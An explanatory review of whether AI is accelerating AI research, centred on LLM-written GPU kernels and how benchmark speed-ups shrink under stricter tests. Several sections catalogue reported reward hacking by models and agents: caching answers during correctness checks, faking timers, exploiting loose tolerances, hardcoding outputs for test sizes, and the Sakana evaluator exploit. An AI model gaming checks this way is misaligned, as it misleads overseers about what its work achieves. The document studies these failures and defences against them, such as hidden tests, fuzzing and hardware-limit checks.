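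The interview is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's summary, not a quotation, and that Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI had helped. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never completely give up human oversight. On a podcast earlier that month, he had said that AI agents controlled only part of the computing used to train the next Gemini models and that people still decided the direction.

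The case for compounding rests on five premises:

- AI systems make the programs behind AI faster than the versions engineers would otherwise run.
- Plenty of further improvement remains to be found.
- Faster parts shorten the whole job of building or running a model.
- The gains extend beyond kernels to most of the work of AI development.
- Each improved system is better at producing the next improvement.

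### Much of the gain comes from weak baselines and flawed tests

Sceptics suspect that reward hacking and slow baselines account for many of the largest speed-ups. A longer search makes reward hacking more likely, because every extra candidate is another chance to find a mistake in the test.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford, 2026) tested seven leading models with a more realistic baseline and stricter checks. The best model's average speed-up fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which means its kernels were on average slower than ordinary PyTorch. The paper concludes that no model consistently beats PyTorch under realistic conditions, and that other researchers' results from the original KernelBench procedure would probably change substantially if retested.

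Other benchmarks give similar results. In *KernelBenchX*, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, 46.6% of the correct kernels ran slower than PyTorch's Eager mode. Repeated revision helped more kernels to compile but lowered their average speed-up, possibly just because the newly repaired kernels were slow. A rising success rate therefore need not mean faster code.

Agarwal and colleagues' main criticism is that earlier studies measured how good generated kernels were without asking how much of a real model's running time those kernels could affect. The sceptical case needs the following to be true:

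- Realistic baselines and stricter tests remove most of the reported speed-ups.
- Experts have already tuned the most important kernels so well that AI systems seldom improve on them.
- The kernels that AI systems do improve account for little of the running time of deployed systems.

Zhang and colleagues don't go as far as this. They gave each model five independent tries at a problem without feedback, which the search systems depend on, and they expect that feedback would make the kernels faster. They also warn that a model that sees which hidden tests it fails could learn to pass them without fixing the fault. When they switched to 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch's default settings are already fast, the best model averaged a 1.63× speed-up on short sequences of operations. Their results are only weak evidence that AI cannot write faster kernels, though they are a strong reason to distrust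 headline figures.

### The gains are real but other things limit them

A company can automate most of its coding without developing models much faster. Google DeepMind may be an example. According to Faisal, the share of its code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that October, finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

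This is hard to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's interview a month later. The report deserves more weight because it is a formal risk assessment and the interview gave no numbers. The report also differs from what METR found at Anthropic. One company may have changed more than the other, or they may be using different standards for what counts as significant.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, explains how so much automation could achieve so little overall. Engineers with AI help can write scripts and fix failures in hours instead of days, but testing an idea still requires time on a cluster of chips, electricity and clean data. Faster engineers then produce more experiments than the hardware can run. O'Shei accepts that AI tools are bringing Anthropic practical gains, but distinguishes this from self-improvement without friction.

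In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems that speed up AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop. They also discuss two things that might stop it: researchers may need rapidly growing computing power to find better algorithms, and each new model takes time to train.

The need to check AI's work is another limit. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI began to write so much of its code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Unlike a shortage of chips, this limit is one a company can remove by checking less. AISI warns that rapid automation could outpace people's ability to measure what new models can do, assess the risks and develop safeguards.

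Human judgement may be the hardest part to replace. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a work session off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the second copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

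Those who expect such limits to hold rely on these premises:

- Computing power and the time that experiments take don't improve nearly as fast as the code.
- People must still check the results and choose what to work on.
- These slower parts take up enough of the whole process to cap the overall gain.
- Improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### Where the views are compatible

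These positions overlap more than they appear to. Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which people keep setting directions and bottlenecks keep moving, which includes much of what O'Shei argues. Anthropic also accepts the sceptics' point about baselines. It reports that Mythos Preview made a small training program 52 times as fast, but warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left and is not a real-world training speed-up. Zhang and colleagues' results concern kernels, so someone could accept all of them and still believe METR's estimate for research as a whole.

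Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, expects runaway progress but agrees that AI assistance doesn't directly supply more chips or data. Linch concludes that AI must have sped up research work by far more than 2× to double overall progress. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much more. Suppose research work takes 60% of the time it takes to develop a model and the remaining steps can't go any faster. Doubling the overall pace then requires research work to go six times as fast, since 0.6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.5. Under the same assumptions, even instant research would make the whole process only 2.5 times as fast, so doubling the pace would already achieve most of the possible gain.

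Real development is more flexible than this. Companies can buy more chips, and faster code lets the chips they have run more experiments. Making a training program run twice as fast helps that job as much as doubling the number of chips. Optimising code is therefore one of the few ways AI can directly ease the shortage of computing power, and the three groups disagree partly about how far this can go.

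### Five questions in dispute

1. **Are the reported speed-ups real?** Sceptics expect most of them to shrink or disappear under better tests. The other two groups need a good number to survive.

2. **How much room is left?** A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows. If the best kernels are already close to that limit, further gains have to come from somewhere else.

3. **Do faster parts make whole systems faster?** Here sceptics and those who expect bottlenecks agree in predicting small savings, whereas compounding requires savings large enough to matter for the next round of development.

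4. **Do the gains extend beyond GPU kernels?** Kernels are unusually easy to test and time. Ordinary software and training methods are a better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research in general.

5. **Does an improved system become better at improving itself?** If it only becomes better at its tasks, the gains could be real, large and widespread and still not compound.

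## Are the reported speed-ups real?

### The Sakana case

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for its chips. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

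*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the propose-test-keep loop. The system translates PyTorch code into a working kernel, then asks several language models for faster versions, four at a time, and shows them up to five earlier kernels. The team ran it on all 250 KernelBench tasks. On their project page, they highlight speed-ups of 381× for one operation and 147× for another, but the median was 1.34× over all the tasks and 1.52× over the 186 on which the kernel at least matched PyTorch.

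Outsiders soon tested the kernels. A Twitter user called @main_horse helped to show that the system had found a flaw in how Sakana's evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. That week's issue of the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported the flaw and, in the same item, predicted that kernels designed by AI would make later systems cheaper to train, so that the gains would compound.

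By 24 February Sakana had apologised, saying that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and could also exploit faults in the benchmark's tasks. The revised paper by Lange and colleagues refers to "a small percentage of cases". David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gain at 10% to 100% (1.1× to 2×), according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Both of the paper's medians fall within that range, so the exploit probably distorted the headline figures much more than the typical result.

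In September 2025 much the same team published a stricter test in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Kernels from a newer version of their system averaged a 3.13× speed-up on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. When the team removed the tasks with flaws that a model could exploit, more than 80 in all, the average fell to 1.49×.

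Some of the discarded tasks had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could pass. In others, the output hardly changed when the inputs did. The most common flaw was baseline code that did needless work, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified by reading the code. Removing these tasks removed some genuine speed-ups as well as false ones. One example is the 51× speed-up from the system's kernel for the diagonal-matrix task, where the PyTorch baseline has this flaw.

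The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with several input sizes and sets of starting weights. It also tests the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change a model's weights. The system's gains on the backward pass were small. Its four kernels ran at 0.97× to 1.20× the speed of PyTorch Eager on an H100 chip.

### Six ways a speed-up can be false

The most direct way for an agent to fake a speed-up is to write code that skips the work. The benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions as hacks. Some submissions saved the right answer during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during the timed runs. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists, among other observed hacks, programs that contain a new kernel but never call it and programs that throw the kernel's result away.

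A related trick is to call an existing library kernel instead of writing a new one. This may not make the program look faster, but it makes the model look better at writing kernels. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Kimi K2.6 solved 23 operations, but code in the required kernel language took up most of the running time on only 10. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 18 and 6.

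A candidate can also pass because the right answer is left over in memory. The evaluator often runs the PyTorch version first to get the correct output. If it then frees the memory holding that output, the GPU may assign the same memory to the candidate's output. A candidate that writes nothing will then pass. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to keep the PyTorch output in memory until the comparison is over. According to Halfacree, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because its system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

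Some candidates interfere with the timing. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once. If the timer measures only one stream, a candidate that puts its work on another appears to finish almost immediately. Other candidates replace the function that reads the clock with one that returns a smaller number. Agents in *SOL-ExecBench* tried both methods.

A loose tolerance lets wrong answers through. KernelBench accepts an output ŷ if every number in it satisfies

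|ŷ − y| ≤ τ + τ|y|

where y is the correct value and τ is the tolerance, 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. This works badly when the correct values are tiny. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of the output must add up to 1, so the average value is about 0.0000025, which is 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance. An output made up entirely of zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros pass on 4 of the 60 tasks they examined with 16-bit numbers, and on 2 of them with 32-bit numbers.

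Two of the kernels in their own results had benefited from this flaw. One scored 283× after writing only 0.3% of its output. The researchers looked into it because no chip could move the data that fast. The other applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its score of 1.741× was believable, and for two days the team thought it was their best result. Nobody had trained the models to exploit the test. A program that searched for cheating also missed both kernels, because it looked for calls to existing libraries and neither kernel made any.

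Code can also fit the test inputs too closely. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the test's exact dimensions, 4,096 × 393,216, and ran a proper kernel for any other size. The program scored a 374× speed-up, and a test that changed only the size of the input would not have caught the problem.

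Finally, the baseline may be too slow. On an H100, a kernel that Lange and colleagues generated for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, was 12.5 times as fast as PyTorch Eager but only 0.18 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler. Another of their kernels was 24.9 times as fast as the compiled code but 0.91 times as fast as Eager. Comparing each kernel with the faster of the two baselines would have shown that neither was an improvement.

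### KernelBench-Verified

The largest recent check on these results is KernelBench-Verified, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026. They gave seven models the 250 KernelBench tasks, asked each model for five separate kernels per task, and counted the fastest correct one. They left out three tasks whose right answer is always zero and ran the rest on NVIDIA H200 chips.

They made two main changes to the original test. The first was to the baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips contain Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. In a mode called TF32, PyTorch can use them for 32-bit numbers by keeping fewer digits of each, which makes some matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. One line of code turns this mode on. KernelBench had left it off, so a generated program could show a large speed-up just by calling NVIDIA's library with TF32 on.

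The second change was a hidden correctness test. The evaluator ran each kernel on the usual random inputs, then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that failed on any of the four sets counted as wrong. The input sizes stayed the same, because tuning a kernel to one size is a legitimate way to make it fast. The evaluator timed the kernels only on the usual inputs.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average speed-up | Tasks on which it beat PyTorch |
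|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88× | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80× | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61× | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60× | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57× | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48× | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47× | 40.9% |

The speed-ups are geometric means over the tasks that each model solved. Under the original procedure, GPT-5.5 had averaged 1.43×.

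Most of that fall came from the baseline. On level 2, turning on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more on level 1, which covers single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×. The new baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. TF32 doesn't affect simple operations like ReLU, which are also the easiest to fake.

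The results are similar when counted by task. The new baseline at least halved the speed-up of one or more models on 21.2% of the tasks, the hidden tests exposed a wrong kernel on 11.6%, and both happened on another 2.4%. On the remaining tasks, nearly two thirds of the total, neither happened for any of the seven models.

Some of the failures were mistakes rather than hacks. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting one number from another of almost the same size, which loses accuracy to rounding. It was accurate enough on inputs between 0 and 1 but gave errors of up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

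Kernels with an average speed-up below 1× can still be useful. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on just over half of the tasks, and an engineer could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. The average also depends on which kernels count as correct. When the researchers made the tolerance ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's level 1 average rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The kernels were the same, but the stricter check rejected many of the slow ones, which add up long lists of numbers and so accumulate more rounding error.

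The choice of baseline is also debatable. The old baseline was fair for someone who needs full 32-bit accuracy and so can't turn on TF32. But the researchers compared the kernels with PyTorch Eager rather than PyTorch's compiler. Comparing them with the compiler would probably have made the models look worse on levels 2 and 3.

The study tested single answers rather than search, so it doesn't show how much of a search system's speed-up would survive. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs of agents that repeatedly revise code, and treats reward hacking as a central failure mode of these systems.

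### Hidden tests and random inputs

A held-out test uses inputs or scores that were not used in the search. The simplest kind draws new random values, but the test works better if the input sizes vary too. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) showed this with fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs, including awkward ones. Sarkar collected 15 correct kernels and nine with mistakes of a kind that language models make. All nine faulty kernels passed a simple test at a single size. Fuzzing caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. With one more pair of kernels added, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

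One of the faulty kernels computed softmax. A GPU handles a row in blocks of fixed size, so the last block may have empty places. Filling them with minus infinity is safe, because softmax turns it into zero. The faulty kernel filled them with zeros, which softmax counts as part of the row. The result was right for a row of 256 numbers, which left no empty places, but wrong for a row of three. The kernel passed all ten tests at ordinary sizes and failed six of ten at sizes chosen to be awkward. Ouyang and colleagues' inputs were all the same size, which helps to explain why they found five random inputs sufficient.

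Some of Sarkar's other examples depend on a very lenient test. One kernel left out a factor of one half and passed the simple test only because the tolerance was larger than the error. Sarkar also planted all the mistakes, so the study doesn't measure how often real models make them. In a 2026 study by Gallego, 16 of 53 apparent wins failed on held-out configurations.

Tests on random inputs can miss bugs whose effects average out. One KernelBench task compares a table of about a billion predictions with a list of labels and returns the average error. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that wrongly matched the labels to the table's rows instead of its columns. Because the predictions and labels were both random, the average hardly changed, and the kernel passed all four of Zhang and colleagues' input sets with a speed-up of 8.3×. This kernel is unusable, but a correct one might well be almost as fast,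 because much of the saving comes from not storing a huge intermediate table.

### Physical limits, code review and proof

A chip can move only so much data per second, which sets a minimum time for many operations. The ReLU task has about 1.6 billion inputs of four bytes each. Reading them all and writing the results means moving 12.9 billion bytes, and an H200 can move at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the task takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. If the PyTorch version took 5 milliseconds, a kernel that did the full computation could be at most 1.9 times as fast, so a score of 374× has to be false.

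This check takes little compute, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the candidate cheated. It catches skipped work and false timings only if they make the reported speed impossible. It would have missed the softmax kernel that scored 1.741×, because its speed was plausible. The evaluator also has to calculate the minimum for the best method. An evaluator who assumed that multiplying by a diagonal matrix required a full matrix multiplication might reject a kernel that correctly skipped the zeros.

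A person or a simple program can also read the code and spot a kernel that is never called or a line that replaces the timer. Where a candidate calls a library, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the library's result with random noise and checks whether the final output changes. If it does, the output depends on the library, and the task's rules determine whether that is allowed.

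Language models can also review code. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to examine 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and beaten PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, of which the researchers judged four to be hacks and two to be legitimate. Another 42 were flagged by only one model, including eight that Claude caught using incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance. Those eight and the four hacks make at least 12 faulty kernels out of 453, or just under 3%, which suggests that most of the surviving speed-ups were real.

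In general programming, where test inputs are often easier to memorise, code review may catch more cheating than held-out tests. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A language model acting as judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection little.

The largest trial of such defences was in public competitions where people and coding agents submitted kernels for AMD chips. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, combined expert-written rules, a check against physical limits, and a language model that looked for new hacks. When the model flagged one with high confidence, the team turned it into a rule that a program could apply with little compute.

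Before KernelGuard was introduced, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. The whole trial lasted 32 days. The fall is large, but there was no similar competition without KernelGuard for comparison, and some cheats may have become harder to recognise. Even so, the earlier rate shows that hacking was common enough to matter when participants could read the evaluator's code.

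Formal verification would go further than any of these methods because it proves that two programs give the same answer on every permitted input, rather than testing a sample. Such a proof would rule out both the ReLU shortcut and the mismatched labels. Verification is most realistic for short kernels with simple loops. Correct kernels can round differently, so the proof must either bound the difference or ignore rounding.

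Even a perfect proof of correctness wouldn't show that the timing and baseline were right or that the task was well designed. In one of the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues excluded, the program subtracts the average of a single number from that number, so the result is always zero. GPT-5.5 scored 34×, 71× and 235× on the three tasks by returning zeros, which was correct but doesn't show that it can write fast kernels.

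Engineers can also avoid some of these problems by limiting what a search system may change. Google DeepMind's engineers, for example, let AlphaEvolve alter only a kernel's tiling rule. Whether such a speed-up is real then depends mainly on how the code was timed and what baseline it was compared with.

### What would settle a claim

Li and colleagues consider a result sound if the outputs are right on all valid inputs, the candidate does the work that the task requires, and the measured time covers all of that work. They used this standard to audit six existing evaluators on 716 candidate kernels. Of the candidates that an evaluator accepted and the audit could judge, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the evaluator. These rates don't apply to kernels in general, because the researchers built some of the candidates as test cases. The evaluators also rejected 5.2% to 12.2%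 of the candidates that passed the audit.

Stricter checking leaves more tasks without an approved kernel. When Li and colleagues used their audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, it approved one for only 62. Of those, 60 were sound, one was unsound, and one had no independent review. The existing evaluators approved kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of their choices were unsafe. The strict audit is the better choice for an engineer about to install a kernel, since keeping the old code is usually safe. But in a search, rejecting so many candidates could throw away good ideas.

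For a particular speed-up, the most convincing test would come from someone who had no part in the search. That person would choose new values and awkward sizes after the search had ended, and compare the results with a more precise calculation. The error should be measured relative to the size of the output. Agarwal and colleagues use

relative error = ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares. They require it to be below 0.02. An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are. They also check how much of the output the kernel has written and, for operations like softmax, whether the rows add up to 1. The amount written has to be compared with the correct output, because some kernels can properly leave half of it as zeros.

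The candidate should be timed in a fresh process that it could not have altered, against the fastest available baseline at the same precision. Timing the baseline against a second copy of itself also helps. Li and colleagues do this before they report a speed-up, and withhold the figure if the two copies' times aren't about equal.

Mistakes in tests can hide real speed-ups as well as create false ones. Agarwal and colleagues found ten mistakes in their own measurements, two of which had hidden real results. In one case, they had forgotten to give the PyTorch version and the candidate kernel the same random weights, which made three correct kernels look badly wrong. They found four of the ten mistakes by running a kernel they already knew to be good through the whole test.

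After these corrections, GPT-5.6's kernels passed every check and beat the fastest baseline on 22 of 56 single operations. The median speed-up among those 22 was 1.235×, and the largest was 3.057×. Three other apparent wins disappeared when the researchers timed them again. The same team generated and checked the kernels, using one type of chip and fixed sizes, so an independent test might rule out a few more. But for single operations, this is better evidence than any of the headline figures, and it suggests modest gains on a substantial minority of tasks.

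## How close the fastest generated kernels come to hardware limits

A median gain of 1.235× could mean that GPT-5.6 writes mediocre kernels, or that PyTorch's kernels already ran almost as fast as the chip allows. We can't tell which from the speed-up alone. When NVIDIA's engineers tested agent-written kernels for *SOL-ExecBench*, they found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and how close it came to the hardware limit, the shortest time in which the chip could do the work. A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit.

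A software baseline changes whenever someone improves the library, but the limit for a given calculation changes only with the chip.

### Calculating the limit

A chip has to do arithmetic and move data. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time:

limit = max(arithmetic operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

An NVIDIA H100 needs at least 139 microseconds to multiply two square matrices with 4,096 rows in 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic comes to 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do about 989 trillion per second. The chip must also read two matrices and write a third, about 101 million bytes in all, which takes 30 microseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the limit.

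Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArc*, gave an agent a detailed, human-written guide to the H100 and eight hours to speed up this multiplication. Its best kernel ran at 766 trillion operations per second, which works out at 179 microseconds. That was 3.2% faster than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which took about 185 microseconds. A kernel that reached the hardware limit would be only 1.29 times as fast as the agent's.

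The formula gives a limit that no kernel can fully reach. It assumes that the chip runs at its peak rate throughout, but real chips slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power. It also leaves out the time needed to launch a kernel.

A limit calculated for one method may not hold for another, as with multiplication by a diagonal matrix. NVIDIA's tool for computing limits uses the sizes of the matrices but not the numbers in them, so it doesn't account for work a kernel could skip because of a pattern in the data. *D2K-Bench* (2026) lets agents change the algorithm. It found that some kernels for Muon, a method of updating a model's weights during training, ran faster than the limit computed from the PyTorch version, so it stopped reporting scores based on the limit.

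### SOL-ExecBench

The "SOL" in *SOL-ExecBench* stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the hardware limit. NVIDIA's team used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models, then selected 235 as problems for its B200 chip. They fall into four groups, each with its own public leaderboard:

- L1 has 94 single operations.
- L2 has 82 longer sequences, such as a whole layer of a network.
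- Quantization has 33 problems that use numbers of eight bits or fewer to save time and memory.
- FlashInfer-Bench has 26 operations used when running language models.

Most problems come in 16 versions with different input sizes, so a kernel tuned to a single size will not score well.

The score depends on how much of the gap between a baseline and the limit a kernel closes. If g is the share of the gap closed, then

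score = 1 ÷ (2 − g)

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that closes half the gap to the hardware limit scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Incorrect kernels score 0. The baseline is fairly strong, because NVIDIA had AI agents optimise the PyTorch code first. NVIDIA keeps the baseline secret and may replace it with a faster one, so scores from different dates aren't always comparable.

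To guard against reward hacking, the evaluator runs each submission in a separate process, clears the chip's cache before every timed run and gives the inputs new memory addresses each time. It fixes the chip's clock speed and bans extra streams. A kernel that beats the limit triggers a review of both the kernel and the limit. The most common hack in NVIDIA's trials, accounting for 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate in lower precision than the problem required.

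### CompoundingKernel

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that led three of the four leaderboards in November 2026. The system starts each problem with only the PyTorch definition and the input sizes and types, without reference kernels, official scores or results from earlier runs. However, the model behind every agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had learned from public code, and the agents could search the web and read parts of CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library of kernel components.

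Each problem has an archive of every correct kernel found so far, with its timings and the kernel it was based on. A language model, the controller, reads the archive and chooses either to build on an existing kernel or to start a new design. It then writes one instruction for each free child agent. The child edits, compiles and times the code, and normally stops at its first correct kernel. Ordinary programs check the kernels and add the correct ones to the archive. Because the archive holds all the memory, engineers could stop the agents, repair the harness and restart without losing progress, which they did more than a dozen times.

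The controller can build on a slow kernel if it looks promising. One problem was to speed up a layer of a language model that used 4-bit numbers. When the best kernel had reached a 9.71× speed-up, the controller requested a new version of the attention step that used the B200's newest instructions. The first attempt reached only 1.52×. A second fixed a fault in how the first used memory and reached 7.10×, and a third put the new attention code into the kernel that was then fastest, raising its speed-up to 13.97×. Kernels built on the 1.52× one eventually reached 27.36×. Kernels not built on it reached 24.87× with far fewer attempts, so building on the slow kernel helped, but perhaps by only 10%.

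The benchmark's website, which times every submission itself, accepted a correct kernel for all 235 problems. On the 209 with public results, the geometric mean speed-up over NVIDIA's baseline was 4.40× and the median was 3.78×. Two kernels were slower than the baseline. The largest speed-up was 1,062×, which is probably due more to a slow baseline for that problem than to the quality of the kernel.

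The measured speed-up depends on the baseline. On 10 November, the kernels for all 235 problems averaged a 4.47× speed-up over NVIDIA's baseline and 11.2× over code from PyTorch's compiler. The second figure is higher partly because Amazon ran the PyTorch comparison on chips running at a higher clock speed.

On 11 November, Amazon's system ranked first on the L1 (0.823), L2 (0.819) and Quantization (0.910) leaderboards. *ForgeKernel* (2026) led the fourth leaderboard, FlashInfer-Bench, on 30 October with a score of 0.815, but Amazon's team has not published its results there. Other teams overtook Amazon on L2 and Quantization in early November, and it regained first place on both only by publishing more of its kernels. It ranked first on 89 of the 209 individual problems, and other teams had faster kernels for the rest.

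Progress on these problems has been quick. In April 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported an average speed-up of 1.38× from a multi-agent system that worked on all 235 problems for about three weeks. Seven months later, another system reached 4.40×. The two systems used different models and amounts of computing, and NVIDIA may have changed the baseline in between, but an increase this large is hard to explain unless the earlier search had left a lot of room for improvement.

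The Amazon result warrants caution because it comes from a single full run on one benchmark. People also gave more agents to problems where the system was just behind the leader, which helps its ranking more than its average speed. The typical kernel is about 7,000 lines long, too much for anyone to check by reading, so Amazon's team relied on extra tests with unfamiliar sizes and extreme values. In one case these tests exposed rounding errors in the fastest kernel at the time, which ran at 5.73×. The repaired version ran at 4.17×, but later kernels built on it reached 15.20×.

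### Measurements, not agents, as the bottleneck

To test the controller, Qu and colleagues compared it with a coded tree search, which used a fixed formula similar to AdaExplore's to choose the next kernel to work on. Both methods used the same kind of child agent and had 24 hours per problem. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, by an average of 14%.

The language-model controller won because it produced 2.4 times as many correct kernels as the tree search in the same time, not because it made better choices. When the researchers compared equal numbers of candidates, the controller was ahead on 15 problems and behind on 23. The tree search left some agents idle because it waited for each batch to finish and then ran smaller batches. A tree search that kept all its agents busy might have done as well, so the test is better evidence for making more attempts than for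 putting a language model in charge.

Adding more agents wouldn't necessarily have produced more attempts. To time a kernel reliably, an agent needs a GPU to itself, so the system locks the chip while the agent uses it. Early in the main run, every GPU was locked, with about five requests waiting for each, yet the chips were busy only 13% of the time. Agents held the lock while a CPU compiled their code and during the 12 to 15 seconds a remote session took to start. Engineers moved compilation outside the lock and made the sessions start almost instantly. These and some smaller changes let the same number of agents test 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same GPUs.

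Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits the search. They haven't tested this directly by varying the number of agents, but another team's figures are consistent with it. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) timed an agent through 40 attempts at one problem. It spent 21% of the time waiting for the language model and 79% compiling, running and profiling code. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would have made that search only about 1.27 times as fast.

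Knowing the hardware limit can help researchers make better use of scarce measurements. Hari and colleagues stopped working on kernels that were near the limit or no longer improving, which saved 19% to 43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the average speed-up.

### Moving a kernel to another chip

A generated kernel's speed-up often varies widely from chip to chip. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran generated kernels on six NVIDIA GPUs and divided each kernel's largest speed-up by its smallest. The median ratio was 2.15, and the largest was 21.4. On an A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on an L20. The study timed PyTorch separately on each chip, so some of the variation may come from PyTorch being better tuned for some chips than others.

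Across all the chips, the median speed-up was 1.0008×, and 46.6% of correct kernels were slower than PyTorch. These results come from older or smaller-scale methods, including single attempts and a few rounds of revision with DeepSeek-V3.2, so they are a poor guide to what a long search with a recent model can do. Moving kernels between chips is still a problem, though. At least 77% of Amazon's kernels contain instructions introduced with the B200's generation of chips. Older chips can't run those instructions, and the next generation may need different ones.

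### Kernels that span several chips

Large models run on many GPUs at once, and the chips spend part of their time exchanging data. The minimum runtime then needs a third term, the bytes sent between chips divided by the speed of the link. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 multi-GPU problems from real software, and on most of them the link sets the minimum. The ordinary PyTorch versions take much longer than that.

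In June 2026 GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 28 of the 87 problems on its first attempt, and 22 of its kernels beat the baseline. With three attempts it solved 36. Gemini 3 Pro's total rose from 24 to 35 when it could run and revise its code, but it stopped improving after about 20 steps. The revisions mostly fixed simple bugs. The remaining failures often involved coordination between chips, such as exchanging data in the wrong order or waiting for one another indefinitely.

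One generated kernel, which combined a matrix multiplication with an exchange of data, cut the time from 320.6 to 87.9 microseconds. This was a 3.6× speed-up, but the hardware limit was 4.99 microseconds. Nobody has published a search on the scale of Amazon's for these problems, so the low scores may partly reflect how little computing Together AI used.

### How much room is left

The score rises more slowly as kernels get faster, so leading scores near 1 can overstate how close those kernels are to the hardware limit. The benchmark's website also lists the speed-up a perfect kernel would achieve. The last column below divides that figure by the speed-up already achieved, which shows how much faster each kernel could still get.

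| Leaderboard | Leading system | Score | Speed-up over baseline | Speed-up at the limit | Further speed-up possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | CompoundingKernel | 0.823 | 4.04× | about 10× | about 2.5× |
| L2 | CompoundingKernel | 0.819 | 3.62× | about 10× | about 2.8× |
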